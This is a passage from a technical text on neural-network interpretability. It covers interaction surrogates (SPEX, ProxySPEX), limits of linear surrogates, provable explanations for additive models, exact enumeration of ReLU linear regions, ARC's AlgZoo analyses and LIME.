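*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) fits a surrogate with interactions between words to a language model's output by hiding parts of a prompt. Its masking design treats each word as a separate on-off switch, so correlation between words in ordinary text doesn't matter. Let $m_i=1$ if the model sees word $i$ and $0$ if a placeholder replaces it. The output $f(m)$ is the score for "positive" if the model classifies film reviews, or a measure of how probable the original answer remains if the model writes answers. The surrogate covers all $2^n$ ways of masking one prompt of $n$ words, but no other prompt.

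Interactions matter here because of phrases such as "never fails to impress". Methods that score words one at a time credit "never" and "fails" separately with positive sentiment, while SPEX attributes it to the pair. It writes the function as a Fourier expansion,

$$f(m)=\sum_{k}F(k)\,(-1)^{\text{number of words in } k \text{ that the model sees}},$$

with one coefficient $F(k)$ for every set of words $k$. If a coin flip decides whether to show each word, these are exactly the ANOVA terms. SPEX assumes that only a few coefficients are large and that each of those involves only a few words.

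SPEX searches by adding coefficients together and then separating them. It queries the model on a structured family of 256 masks and takes the Fourier transform of the outputs, which gives 256 totals. Each coefficient contributes to exactly one total. If only about a hundred coefficients are large, many totals contain just one of them, plus some noise from the small ones.

To find out which set of words a coefficient belongs to, SPEX repeats the queries with certain words switched in every mask, hiding them where they were visible and showing them where they were hidden. This reverses the sign of $F(k)$ if $k$ contains an odd number of the switched words. Switching one word at a time would identify the set, but would take $n$ repetitions. For example, if a total changed sign only when word 3 or word 7 was switched, its coefficient would belong to that pair. SPEX instead switches groups of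 words chosen from an error-correcting code, and needs only about $5\log_2 n$ repetitions to identify sets of up to five words. Once a coefficient is identified, SPEX subtracts it from the other totals, which can leave another coefficient alone in its total.

For 100 words, Kang and colleagues used 31,488 queries (three families of 256 masks, with 41 repetitions of each), while there are over 79 million possible sets of up to five words. For 1,000 words, they used only 43,008 queries. They then measured $R^2$ on 10,000 random masks per prompt. The table compares SPEX with LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that score each word or sentence separately. LIME fits a weighted sum, and SHAP divides up the output by a rule from game theory.

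| Task and prompt length | SPEX | LIME | SHAP | Average number of SPEX terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 370 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 | 82 |
| Questions on a paragraph, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | −0.07 | 77 |
| Questions on a paragraph, 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.46 | −0.23 | 36 |
| Questions on several articles, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | −1.09 | 108 |
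| Questions on several articles, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 | 73 |

SHAP does badly partly because its scores have to add up to the output on the complete prompt, not predict outputs under random masking. SPEX beats LIME in every row, but on the longest prompts it still misses between 29% and 45% of the variance. Some of this may be due to structure that its search failed to find. On questions with 16 to 31 sentences, a method that tries every set of up to three sentences reached 0.72, against 0.67 for SPEX.

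Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to investigate a wrong answer. They changed the trolley problem so that the trolley is heading *away* from the five people, and added an irrelevant sentence about not having stretched before pulling the lever. Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, answered correctly only 11.8% of the time. SPEX assigned many words in the irrelevant sentence a negative effect on the correct answer, and deleting the sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%. This is better evidence than a plausible-looking explanation, because a change based on the surrogate had the expected effect.

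*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) found that interactions were sparse across several language models and datasets, with a few large and the vast majority close to zero. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that the largest 3% to 5% of interactions were enough to closely match a model's outputs on masked inputs. Even 3% can be a lot of terms, though, since 3% of all the possible sets is about 31 for ten inputs and about 31,000 for twenty.

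### Interactions that build on smaller ones

Running tens of thousands of queries for each prompt takes a lot of computation. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number by using a second kind of structure. When three words together have a large effect, some pairs and single words among them usually do too. The researchers removed one member from each of the largest interactions that SPEX had found in film reviews and captioned images, and in more than 80% of cases the smaller set was also among the largest interactions.

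Decision trees are good at finding this pattern because they grow one question at a time, choosing whichever question most improves the fit. ProxySPEX fits boosted trees, a sum of many small trees in which each corrects the errors of those before it, to the model's outputs on random masks. It then converts the trees exactly into Fourier terms. If a question about word $i$ leads to the value $L$ when the word is hidden and $R$ when it is visible, the result equals

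$$\frac{L+R}{2}+(-1)^{m_i}\,\frac{L-R}{2},$$

and applying this formula from the leaves upwards gives the whole expansion. About 200 terms were enough to match the accuracy of the full set of trees.

Butler and colleagues used between $2n\log_2 n$ and $8n\log_2 n$ masks. For 256 words, that is 4,096 to 16,384 masks, compared with 35,328 for SPEX in its standard setting. They report that ProxySPEX matches the faithfulness of SPEX with about a tenth of the queries, and that its $R^2$ is about 15% to 25% higher than that of a linear surrogate. The language models in these tests were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the results carry over to leading systems.

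The same procedure can describe parts of a network instead of words. Butler and colleagues switched the 96 attention heads in three layers of Llama 3.1 8B on and off in 5,000 random combinations and measured the model's accuracy on history questions for each one. They then used the surrogate to choose which heads to remove. The pruned model did better on unseen questions than one pruned with a linear surrogate, so the interactions between heads helped predict the effect of an edit.

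Boosted trees do badly when large interactions appear without smaller ones. Suppose the output depends only on whether the number of visible words among five is odd or even. Knowing which of any four are visible doesn't help predict the output, so a tree's first split can't improve the fit. Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness on an artificial function made of ten such five-way interactions. SPEX doesn't need the smaller interactions, but it can fail if the function isn't sparse.

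### Close agreement without the network's accuracy

A surrogate can match a network closely and still miss what makes the network better than a simpler model. Eshbaugh defines a network's linearity score $\lambda(f)$ as the $R^2$ between the network and the best linear surrogate. As a check, he trained a network on noisy samples of $x\sin x$ for $x$ between −4 and 4. The network fitted the data well ($R^2=0.98$), but its linearity score was −0.01 because no straight line comes close to this function.

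On a dataset of medical insurance costs, the linearity score was high, at 0.92, but the surrogate predicted the actual costs less accurately than a linear model trained directly on the data. The $R^2$ was 0.87 for the network, 0.78 for the linear model, and 0.67 for the surrogate. The network's advantage over the linear model was only 9% of the variance in costs, so the 8% of the variance in the network's output that the surrogate missed was large enough to contain everything that distinguished the network from a linear model.

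The surrogate did worse than the plain linear model, which is more surprising. If a network's errors are uncorrelated with its inputs, the best linear surrogate for the network is the same as the best linear model of the data. The difference here probably comes from this network's systematic errors or from chance in a limited sample, and shouldn't be expected in general.

Eshbaugh's third dataset was California house prices. He trained the network on districts in the middle 80% of the income range and tested it on the top and bottom tenths as well. The linearity score was about 0.65 in both the middle and the top tenth. The surrogate's typical prediction error was 0.199 higher than the network's in the middle, but 0.086 lower in the top tenth. The surrogate described the network equally well in both groups, but the network was less reliable in the top tenth. In the bottom tenth the linearity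 score fell to 0.29, so a surrogate that is tolerable overall can describe one group poorly.

An inspector who wants to know what a network does can still judge a simpler model by its agreement with the network. But agreement is the wrong measure for explaining why the network is accurate or deciding whether to trust it on new data.

### Proofs about additive models

Developers can train a network in additive form from the start instead of fitting an additive model to a finished network. A neural additive model computes $f(x)=\beta_0+\sum_i f_i(x_i)$, where each $f_i$ is a small network with a single input. Anyone can plot each $f_i$ as a curve, and the plots together describe the whole model.

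*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) shows that the additive form also makes some proofs require much less computation. The paper looks for the smallest set of inputs that, when held fixed, guarantees that changing the others by up to $\varepsilon$ cannot alter the decision. For general networks, finding this set can take exponentially many calls to a verifier, a program that proves statements about a network's outputs over a whole region of inputs. In an additive model, the most that each input can lower the score does not depend on the other inputs, so the worst case is the sum of these maximum drops.

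Suppose the score is 1 above the cut-off and the largest possible drops from five inputs are 0.15, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. Letting the first three inputs vary lowers the score by at most 0.65, but adding the fourth could lower it by 1.25, so the smallest sufficient set consists of the last two. The usual method for general networks lets inputs vary in an arbitrary order for as long as the decision stays safe. If it starts with the input whose drop is 0.9, it can't let any others vary and returns a set of four. None of the four can be left out, but the set is twice as large as necessary.

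Bassan and colleagues use a verifier to choose the order in which to drop inputs, then find the cut-off by binary search, so the number of calls on the full model grows only logarithmically with the number of inputs. On a breast cancer dataset, their method found sets of 4.0 inputs on average in 36 seconds, while the usual method found sets of about 16 in over 630 seconds. On the FICO HELOC credit-risk dataset, it found sets of 5.6 inputs, compared with 9.5 for the better of two orderings, but took longer (318 seconds against 250).

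They also tried replacing the verifier with 1,000 evenly spaced samples of each curve. This took only five to seven seconds and gave even shorter explanations, but the verifier confirmed just 31% of them on one dataset and 25% on another. Sampling can miss a dip between points even in functions of one input, which don't suffer from the curse of dimensionality. Plots drawn from samples have the same weakness.

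Many tasks depend on interactions between inputs, which a standard neural additive model can't represent. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) allow terms with several inputs. They prove that finding the smallest sufficient set of inputs then becomes as hard as it is for general networks, even if the number of inputs per term is capped at a constant. Under standard assumptions, no method can always find this set with a polynomial number of verifier calls.

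The worst cases of different terms may require conflicting inputs. In an example from Refaeli and colleagues, two terms share the input $x_2$, which can be 0 or 1. Their values are −2 and 3 if $x_2=0$, and 3 and −2 if $x_2=1$, so the total is always 1. Adding the separate worst cases gives −4, which is impossible because $x_2$ would have to be 0 and 1 at once.

One solution is to accept the pessimistic total. The explanations are still valid but may include more inputs than necessary. This approach was the fastest on eight of nine datasets but gave the smallest explanations on only four. The other solution is to limit how terms overlap, so that they fall into separate groups of a few inputs each. Refaeli and colleagues can then find the true minimum, and their explanations were the smallest on all nine datasets. On FICO HELOC they used 21% of the inputs on average, compared with 55% for the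 better of the usual methods. Larger interactions make the minimum harder to find. In a model of bicycle rentals, raising the limit from two inputs per term to four increased accuracy from 0.916 to 0.930, but the search no longer finished for every input.

These proofs apply to the additive model itself. If an inspector fits an additive model to another network, a proof about the additive model carries over to that network only if the uniform error is smaller than the worst-case margin. As the previous section showed, computing the uniform error is intractable in general.

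### Recognising a bad surrogate

Each form of surrogate fails on different functions, so the choice of form is a hypothesis about the network that the inspector can test.

| Surrogate | Works well for | Works badly for | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Rules that a few questions can settle | Sums of many small effects | Agreement improves only as the tree becomes too large to read |
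| Additive model | Separate effects of single inputs | Interactions | Agreement levels off below 1, however many queries |
| SPEX | A few interactions of up to about five inputs | Variance spread over many terms | Low agreement on new masks |
| ProxySPEX | Interactions that build on smaller ones | Large interactions without smaller ones | The boosted trees themselves predict new masks badly |

When agreement is low, the inspector can find out why by adding queries. If agreement keeps rising, the surrogate needed more data, but if it levels off, the surrogate's form is probably wrong. In Butler and colleagues' experiments, for example, linear surrogates stopped improving while ProxySPEX continued to improve. Fitting both an additive model and one with pair terms shows how much the pairs matter.

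Even when overall agreement is high, the California results are a reason to measure agreement separately for each group that matters, and to measure it again when the population changes. Listing the held-out inputs on which the simpler model and the network disagree most can reveal a missing rule that doesn't show up in the average.

All of these checks can miss rare behaviour, such as the trigger in the twenty-input network. If the surrogate and the network make the same decision on 10,000 out of 10,000 random held-out inputs, the inspector can be 95% confident only that they disagree on less than about 0.03% of inputs from the same distribution.

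## Can a network be written out as linear pieces?

A ReLU network's function is piecewise linear, and its weights determine every piece. An inspector who has the weights therefore doesn't have to guess the function's form, as they would when fitting a surrogate. A complete list of the pieces would have zero error on every input, but its usefulness depends on its length.

### From activation pattern to linear map

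A network's activation pattern is which of its ReLU units are on and which are off. As long as this pattern stays the same, each unit either passes its input through unchanged or outputs zero, so each layer only multiplies its input by a fixed matrix and adds constants.

Take a network with $L$ hidden layers, weight matrices $W_0,\dots,W_L$ and biases $b_0,\dots,b_L$. Let $D_l$ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit of layer $l$ that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, substitute each layer into the next and obtain

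$$f(x)=W_LD_LW_{L-1}D_{L-1}\cdots W_1D_1W_0\,x+c,\qquad c=b_L+\sum_{l=1}^{L}W_LD_L\cdots W_lD_l\,b_{l-1}.$$

A small network from Knauth (2020), in *The Self-Simplifying Machine*, shows the formula at work. It has two inputs, a layer of three units, a layer of two units and one output score:

$$W_0=\begin{pmatrix}3&2\\-1&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\ b_0=\begin{pmatrix}2\\-1\\-1\end{pmatrix},\quad W_1=\begin{pmatrix}2&1&-5\\0&7&-4\end{pmatrix},\ b_1=\begin{pmatrix}-2\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&-4\end{pmatrix},\ b_2=-5.$$

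At the input $(2,1)$, the first layer's units receive 10, −2 and 1, so the middle unit is off. The second layer's units receive 13 and −3, so the second unit is off. Multiplying out the matrices with those two units deleted gives $f(x)=x_1+4x_2+2$, which equals 8 at this input. The same formula holds for every input that leaves the same units on and off.

Each unit adds one linear inequality that an input must satisfy for a pattern to apply. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) proves that the inputs sharing a pattern therefore form a convex polytope, a region with flat sides and no dents. Two of the five inequalities for Knauth's pattern follow from the other three, which are $x_1\ge1.25$, $x_2\le x_1+1$ and $x_1+4x_2>-7$. The formula and these three inequalities fully describe the network's function inside that region.

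An even smaller network can be written out completely. The function

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-0.5)$$

has two units, which switch along the lines $x_1+x_2=0$ and $x_2=0.5$. The lines cross and cut the plane into four linear regions.

| First unit | Second unit | Output |
|---|---|---|
| off | off | $0$ |
| on | off | $x_1+x_2$ |
| off | on | $1-2x_2$ |
| on | on | $x_1-x_2+1$ |

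Neighbouring pieces always agree along their common border. For instance, $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2+1$ both equal $x_1+0.5$ on the line $x_2=0.5$. The table also gives the exact decision boundary. If a lender approves every applicant whose score is above zero, the four rows show that approval requires only that $x_1>-x_2$ and $x_1>x_2-1$.

### Counting the pieces

In a network with one hidden layer, each unit switches along a hyperplane, which is a line if there are two inputs and a plane if there are three. Chen, Garudadri and Rao, in *Improved Bounds on Neural Complexity for Representing Piecewise Linear Functions*, recall that a theorem of Thomas Zaslavsky gives the largest possible number of regions. For $n$ hyperplanes in $d$ dimensions it is

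$$\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{n}{k}.$$

With two inputs, eight units correspond to eight lines in a plane, which form at most $1+8+28=37$ regions, so most of the 256 conceivable patterns cannot occur. The trading firm Jane Street illustrates this case on its blog. More inputs allow more regions. With 100 units and ten inputs the count is about $1.9\times10^{13}$, and once there are at least as many inputs as units, the formula gives $2^n$, so every conceivable pattern can occur.

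Depth can add many more. A second-layer unit has a straight boundary inside each first-layer region, but the boundary bends where it crosses into the next region, because the linear map feeding the unit changes there. To see how quickly pieces can multiply, take

$$t(x)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac12),$$

which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1. Feeding the output into a second copy of $t$ makes the result rise and fall twice, and each further copy doubles the number of pieces. Twenty copies in a row use 40 units and produce $2^{20}$ pieces, over a million. In a single layer, 40 units can produce at most 41. Guido Montúfar and colleagues showed in 2014 that the maximum number of regions also grows exponentially with depth when there are many inputs.

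The million-piece example depends on carefully chosen weights. Boris Hanin and David Rolnick (2019) found that networks with random weights have far fewer regions than the maximum, and that training doesn't change this much. Berzins (2023) reports their result in *Polyhedral Complex Extraction from ReLU Networks using Edge Subdivision*, saying that the number of regions grows no faster than about $N^d/d!$ for a network with $N$ units and $d$ inputs. That is close to the count for a single layer of $N$ units, so depth adds few regions in typical networks. But the number still grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Berzins cites a digit classifier with 784 inputs and 22 hidden units that has millions of regions, which took tens of hours to count on a server.

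The number of pieces near real data may matter more to an inspector than the total. Niket Patel and Guido Montúfar (2025) prove in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* that networks with low-dimensional internal representations have a lower density of linear regions where the data lie. This gives some reason to hope that the list of pieces near the data will be short, though a rare input can still fall in a piece far from the data.

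### Listing the pieces that data reach

Listing only the linear pieces in use takes the least computation. OpenBox, a method by Chu and colleagues, runs each training input through the network and records its activation pattern. For each new pattern, it computes the linear map and the inequalities that bound the region. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of training inputs, regardless of how many other regions exist.

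On small networks this can produce very short lists. Chu and colleagues trained networks with ten hidden units to tell apart two kinds of clothing in 784-pixel images. Of the 1,024 possible patterns, the training images produced 78 in the network for ankle boots and bags, and 23 in the one for coats and pullovers. Retraining the networks with weights constrained to be non-negative and mostly zero reduced the counts to 3 and 18, with almost no change in test accuracy. In the constrained coat network, a single region held over 98% of the training images, so one linear classifier described the network's behavior on nearly all of them.

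Sudjianto and colleagues call the same procedure unwrapping and apply it to larger networks, with four layers of 40 units. A network trained on a wavy curve with a single input had 64 pieces in use, and one that separated two concentric circles had 530. For a network trained on about 7,900 applicants from the FICO HELOC credit data, with 35 inputs, unwrapping produced 7,423 pieces.

That is almost one formula per applicant. Each piece has 35 coefficients and a constant, so the list contains about 267,000 numbers, not counting those that describe the regions' borders. The network itself has 6,401 parameters. The exact description is more than 40 times as long as the network, and on the training data it comes close to the lookup table rejected as an explanation in the first section. In 98% of the pieces, all the training applicants had the same outcome, usually because there was only one applicant.

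A list built from data also becomes incomplete when a new input has a new pattern. The twenty-input network from the first section has two regions. Its summary $g(x)=x_1$ is the exact formula for one, and the formula for the other is $11x_1+10x_2+\dots+10x_{20}-190$. If no training input falls in the second region, OpenBox lists only the first formula and omits the behaviour that an inspector would most want to find.

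### Listing every piece

An inspector has to work from the weights to find regions that no data reach. The simplest program, which Jane Street sketches, goes through the network layer by layer. Inside each region found so far, it tries every on-off combination of the next layer's units and keeps the combinations whose inequalities have a solution. A layer of eight units needs 256 trials per region, which is manageable, but a layer of 40 units would need about $10^{12}$.

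Region subdivision needs less computation because it takes the units one at a time and cuts only the regions that each new unit's boundary crosses. SplineCam, a 2023 program by Ahmed Imtiaz Humayun and colleagues, uses this approach to draw exact pictures of networks with two inputs. Berzins points out that neighbouring regions share edges, so a program that treats each region separately computes the same corner many times.

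His alternative, edge subdivision, tracks only corners and the edges between them. It starts with a box of inputs. For each unit, it evaluates the network at every corner and finds the edges where the unit's input has opposite signs at the two ends. Since that input is linear along each edge, linear interpolation gives the point where it crosses zero. In the two-unit example, the second unit's input is −1.5 at the corner $(1,-1)$ and 0.5 at the corner $(1,1)$, so the unit switches three quarters of the way up, at $x_2=0.5$. The method splits the edge there, connects new corners that lie on the same flat face, and moves on to the next unit.

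Edge subdivision handles millions of corners and edges in seconds on a consumer graphics card. On networks with two inputs, it ran about 20 times as fast as SplineCam on average. Berzins tested it on networks of four layers with 10 to 40 units each. He considers it impractical above eight inputs, even for small networks, because the number of pieces grows too fast for any method to list them.

| Method | Pieces listed | Networks handled | Main limit |
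|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBox | Those that training data reach | 784 inputs, 10 hidden units | Misses regions without data |
| Unwrapping | Those that training data reach | 35 inputs, 160 hidden units | Misses regions without data |
| SplineCam | All | Two inputs | Two dimensions only |
| Edge subdivision | All within a box | Up to about eight inputs | Growth with the number of inputs |

### Trees and formulas

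An exact list of pieces can also be written as a decision tree. Each branching node tests whether a particular unit is on, and each path through the tree ends in a linear formula. For the two-unit network, the tree first tests whether $x_1+x_2$ is positive, then whether $x_2$ exceeds 0.5, which gives four leaves. In a deep network, the input conditions for later tests depend on the earlier results, because those results determine the linear map from the input to the later units.

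*Towards Formal Explainability* (Schlüter, 2025) builds trees of this kind for piecewise linear networks and prunes paths that no input can follow, so the tree remains exact. With Jane Street's eight units and two inputs, pruning would reduce 256 leaves to at most 37. As in a soft tree, though, the tests combine all the inputs and are hard to read.

The same function can also take the form of a single expression built from maxima and minima, known as a lattice representation. For each region, one takes the minimum of all the linear formulas that are at least as large as $f$ throughout that region, and the maximum of these minima is $f$ itself. The two-unit network becomes

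$$f(x)=\max\big\{\min(0,\;1-2x_2),\ \min(x_1+x_2,\;x_1-x_2+1)\big\}.$$

*Regional, Lattice and Logical Representations of Neural Networks* (2025) gives an algorithm that translates a ReLU network into a list of regions. Such a formula follows from the list if the regions meet a further condition.

Chen and colleagues use the lattice form to convert a list of pieces into a network. They prove that any continuous function with $q$ linear pieces has a ReLU network with at most on the order of $q^2$ hidden units, however many inputs it has. A short list of pieces can therefore always be turned into a fairly small network, but a small network can need a very long list, as the 40 units with a million pieces show. Writing out the pieces would thus shorten a network's description little, if at all, and could make it far longer.

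### Merging and pruning

Many pieces may have nearly the same formula, in which case an inspector could treat them as one. Sudjianto and colleagues group pieces whose coefficients are similar and whose regions are close together. They then merge groups that have few training examples into larger neighbours and fit a new linear model to the data in each group.

The table gives the number of pieces in one trained network before merging, and averages over 100 runs after merging. For the first and third datasets, performance is the mean squared error, where lower is better. For the others, it is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one.

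| Data | Inputs | Pieces before | Groups after | Network | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wavy curve | 1 | 64 | 10.3 | 0.049 | 0.072 |
| Two circles | 2 | 530 | 9.4 | 0.917 | 0.872 |
| Boston house prices | 13 | 155 | 4.0 | 0.0074 | 0.0079 |
| FICO credit risk | 35 | 7,423 | 1.6 | 0.800 | 0.805 |

Merging loses the most accuracy where the function actually curves. For the credit data it loses none, and the 7,423 pieces often collapse into one. Sudjianto and colleagues conclude that the network was needlessly complicated for that dataset and that logistic regression, an ordinary linear classifier, would have been enough.

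They also tried the method on home loans, using 55 inputs and a network with two layers of five units. Merging reduced 62 regions to three. The largest region held 85% of the training loans, a mix of defaults and repayments. In that region, the credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value mattered most. Among the riskiest loans, the main factor was whether the borrower was already behind on payments. The AUC on test loans rose from 0.832 to 0.839.

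This improvement helps a lender who wants a better model, but it also means that the merged model is a different function from the network. Sudjianto and colleagues fit the new formulas to the actual loan outcomes, not to the network's outputs, and report how well the merged model predicts those outcomes. They don't report how often it agrees with the network, so a reader can't tell how faithfully it summarizes the network. The merged model also still needs the original network to determine which of the three formulas applies to each loan. To remove that dependence, the researchers "flatten" the model, using each formula as one unit of a new single-layer network. With three hidden units, this new network reached an AUC of 0.837, but it is also a different model from the original network.

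If an inspector cares about only part of a network's function, pruning can preserve that part exactly. Berzins trained a network with two inputs and 100 hidden units so that its decision boundary traced the outline of a rabbit. Any unit that is off everywhere along the outline has no effect on it. Deleting these units reduced the network from 2,751 parameters to 589 without moving the outline, although values elsewhere could change.

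Some researchers study the linear pieces of large networks without listing them. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Sid Black, Lee Sharkey and colleagues (2022) propose groups of neighbouring regions, rather than single neurons or directions, as the basic units of meaning inside a network. In image classifiers and language models, they found that region boundaries tend to be denser between inputs with different meanings. Boundary density can be measured even in networks with too many pieces to count, but it doesn't provide the exact formula for each piece.

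### What exact pieces are good for

If the list of linear pieces is short, an inspector can check a network much as a statistician checks a regression. In the home-loan network, Sudjianto and colleagues could verify that a higher credit score lowered the predicted risk of default, as a bank would expect. If an input's coefficient is positive in some pieces and negative in others, its effect reverses or depends on other inputs, and the inspector knows which pieces to examine.

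Exact formulas also make explanations more stable. Chu and colleagues compared the explanation of each clothing image with that of its nearest neighbour. For about half the images, OpenBox gave both the same explanation because they lay in the same region. LIME, which fits a new approximation around every image, gave less similar explanations throughout. The researchers also used the formulas to explain mistakes, such as a coat misclassified as a pullover because its scattered mosaic pattern matched the pixels the network associated with pullovers.

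With hundreds of inputs, an inspector can still obtain an exact picture of a two-dimensional slice. Choose a starting input $p$ and two directions $u$ and $v$, and consider only inputs of the form $p+su+tv$. The first layer then receives

$$(W_0u)\,s+(W_0v)\,t+(W_0p+b_0),$$

so on the slice the network is an ordinary ReLU network with two inputs, $s$ and $t$. SplineCam or edge subdivision can draw all its regions, and Schlüter uses slices to display actual decision boundaries. An inspector could look at the slice through three loan applications and see exactly where the decision changes between them. But a 784-dimensional space contains infinitely many slices, and a clean picture of one is no evidence about the others.

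### Ten, 32 and 432 parameters

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, has examined how far a piece-by-piece analysis can go if the aim is to understand a whole network. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. The networks that ARC has studied longest read a sequence of $n$ numbers and report the position of the second largest. They read one number at a time and keep a state $h$ of $d$ hidden units:

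$$h_{t+1}=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{hh}h_t+W^{hi}x_t),\qquad \text{scores}=W^{oh}h_n .$$

The state starts at zero, and the answer is the position with the highest score. ARC wants to explain why each network is accurate on normally distributed random numbers, and counts an explanation as successful only if it leads to an estimate of that accuracy.

The smallest case has two hidden units and two numbers, so the second largest is simply the smaller one. Its ten parameters can solve the task perfectly. ARC gives a handmade solution with

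$$W^{hi}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix},\quad W^{hh}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\quad W^{oh}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

After the first number, the state is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_0)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_0)$. After the second, it is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_0)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_0-x_1)$. The scores are then $x_1-x_0$ for the first position and $x_0-x_1$ for the second, so the smaller number always gets the higher score.

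The trained network has the same arrangement of signs but less tidy weights, and it is wrong on about one in 13,000 inputs. ARC explains this using the difference between the two scores. In every linear piece, the difference has the form $a_0x_0-a_1x_1$, with both coefficients positive, and the pieces are wedges that meet at the origin. In four of the six wedges that matter, checking which coefficient is larger proves that the answer is always right. In the other two, the coefficients should be equal but differ by about one part in $2^{11}$. This tilts the decision boundary slightly away from the line $x_0=x_1$, and the network gives the wrong answer in the thin slivers between them. Since the random inputs are equally likely to point in any direction, the error rate is the slivers' share of a full circle, about 1 in $2\pi\times2^{11}\approx13{,}000$, which closely matches the measured rate.

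ARC judges such explanations by surprise accounting, which measures in bits how much luck an explanation leaves unexplained. A check with two equally likely outcomes counts as one bit. Finding that two numbers agree to one part in $2^{11}$ counts as 11 bits, because it would happen by chance only about once in $2^{11}$ times. ARC adds the bits from these checks to whatever surprise remains in the network's accuracy once the explanation is known. It considers a network fully understood if the total is no larger than the bits of optimisation that training used to select the network, roughly a measure of how far training narrowed down the possible weights.

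For the ten-parameter network, the signs of the weights take 10 bits, and comparing the sizes of four of them with 1 takes another 4. The comparisons in the four wedges take 4 bits, and the two near-equalities take 22. Almost no surprise remains, so the total is about 40 bits. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the amount of optimisation that training needed, since training had to make the two pairs of coefficients nearly equal. It is fairly comfortable calling the network fully understood.

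The accounting also shows precisely why checking every region no longer counts as an explanation in larger networks. The bits of optimisation cannot exceed the storage size of the weights. At 16 bits each, 432 weights hold 6,912 bits, so an explanation that checked a million regions at one bit each would far exceed the limit. Such an explanation could be correct in every detail and still treat the network's accuracy as a million separate coincidences.

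ARC needed shortcuts even for a network with four hidden units, three input numbers and 32 parameters, which is right 98.5% of the time. It used approximate symmetries between parts of the network to check groups of regions together. The resulting accuracy estimates were about as efficient as running the network on random samples. ARC believes it more or less fully understands this network, but is less sure than for the smaller one. The analysis also led to a handmade version that is right 99.99% of the time.

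The next network that ARC studied in depth has 16 hidden units and 432 parameters, takes ten numbers as input, and is right 95.3% of the time. Going through its regions is no longer feasible, so ARC looked for units whose function it could recognise. Two of them together keep a running maximum. Their sum is the largest number so far, or zero if all have been negative. At the next step, one unit equals the previous sum and the other equals the amount by which the new number exceeds it, or zero if it doesn't, so the two again add up to the maximum.

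Three more units build on these two. One computes the overall maximum minus the latest number. The other two do the same with a maximum that leaves out one earlier number. This maximum is lower than the overall maximum only if the omitted number was the largest, in which case it equals the second largest number, if that number is positive. ARC extended the idea to a handmade network with 22 hidden units, which leaves out each of the ten positions in turn and is right 99% of the time.

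The handmade network shows one good way to do the task, but it doesn't explain the trained one. Most of the other 11 units have dense connections, and ARC could not match them to units in the handmade network. The descriptions of the five units are also approximate, and the errors grow as the units become more complicated. ARC has not been able to use this partial understanding to estimate the 95.3% accuracy adequately. It has published the problem as an open challenge, and says it would be a major research breakthrough to estimate the accuracy from the weights as well as random sampling does with the same amount of computation.

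## How far does a linear explanation of one input reach?

A complete explanation is out of reach even for ARC's network of 432 parameters, but many inspectors only want to know why a lender refused one applicant or why a model gave one answer. A linear explanation gives each feature of that input a weight, so a credit model with 35 features needs only 35 numbers. The weights describe the network near that input, and the explanation is more useful the farther from the input they stay accurate.

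### Two ways to get the weights

An inspector with access to the network's weights can differentiate it. The gradient $\nabla f(x)$ lists how fast the output changes with each input, and gives the approximation

$$f(x+h)\approx f(x)+\nabla f(x)\cdot h .$$

An inspector with only query access can fit a linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input. The best-known method is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced. LIME first describes the input $x$ as a list of parts that can be present or absent, such as words or patches of an image. It deletes random parts, runs the network on each altered copy $z$, and records which parts remain in a list $z'$ of ones and zeros. The explanation is then

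$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\ \sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}.$$

Here $G$ is the set of linear models and $D$ is a distance measure. The weight $\pi_x$ makes close copies count more than distant ones, and the width $\sigma$ sets what counts as close. The penalty $\Omega$ rules out any explanation with more than $K$ features. Finding the best $K$ features exactly is intractable, so LIME selects $K$ features approximately and then fits their weights by least squares.

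Such explanations can expose faults in a classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues trained one to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out messages. LIME attributed one of its predictions to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset, which could not be seen from its accuracy.

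Ribeiro and colleagues also warn that if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring how well the explanation matches the model on the altered copies and reporting the result to the user.

### The distance to the nearest bend

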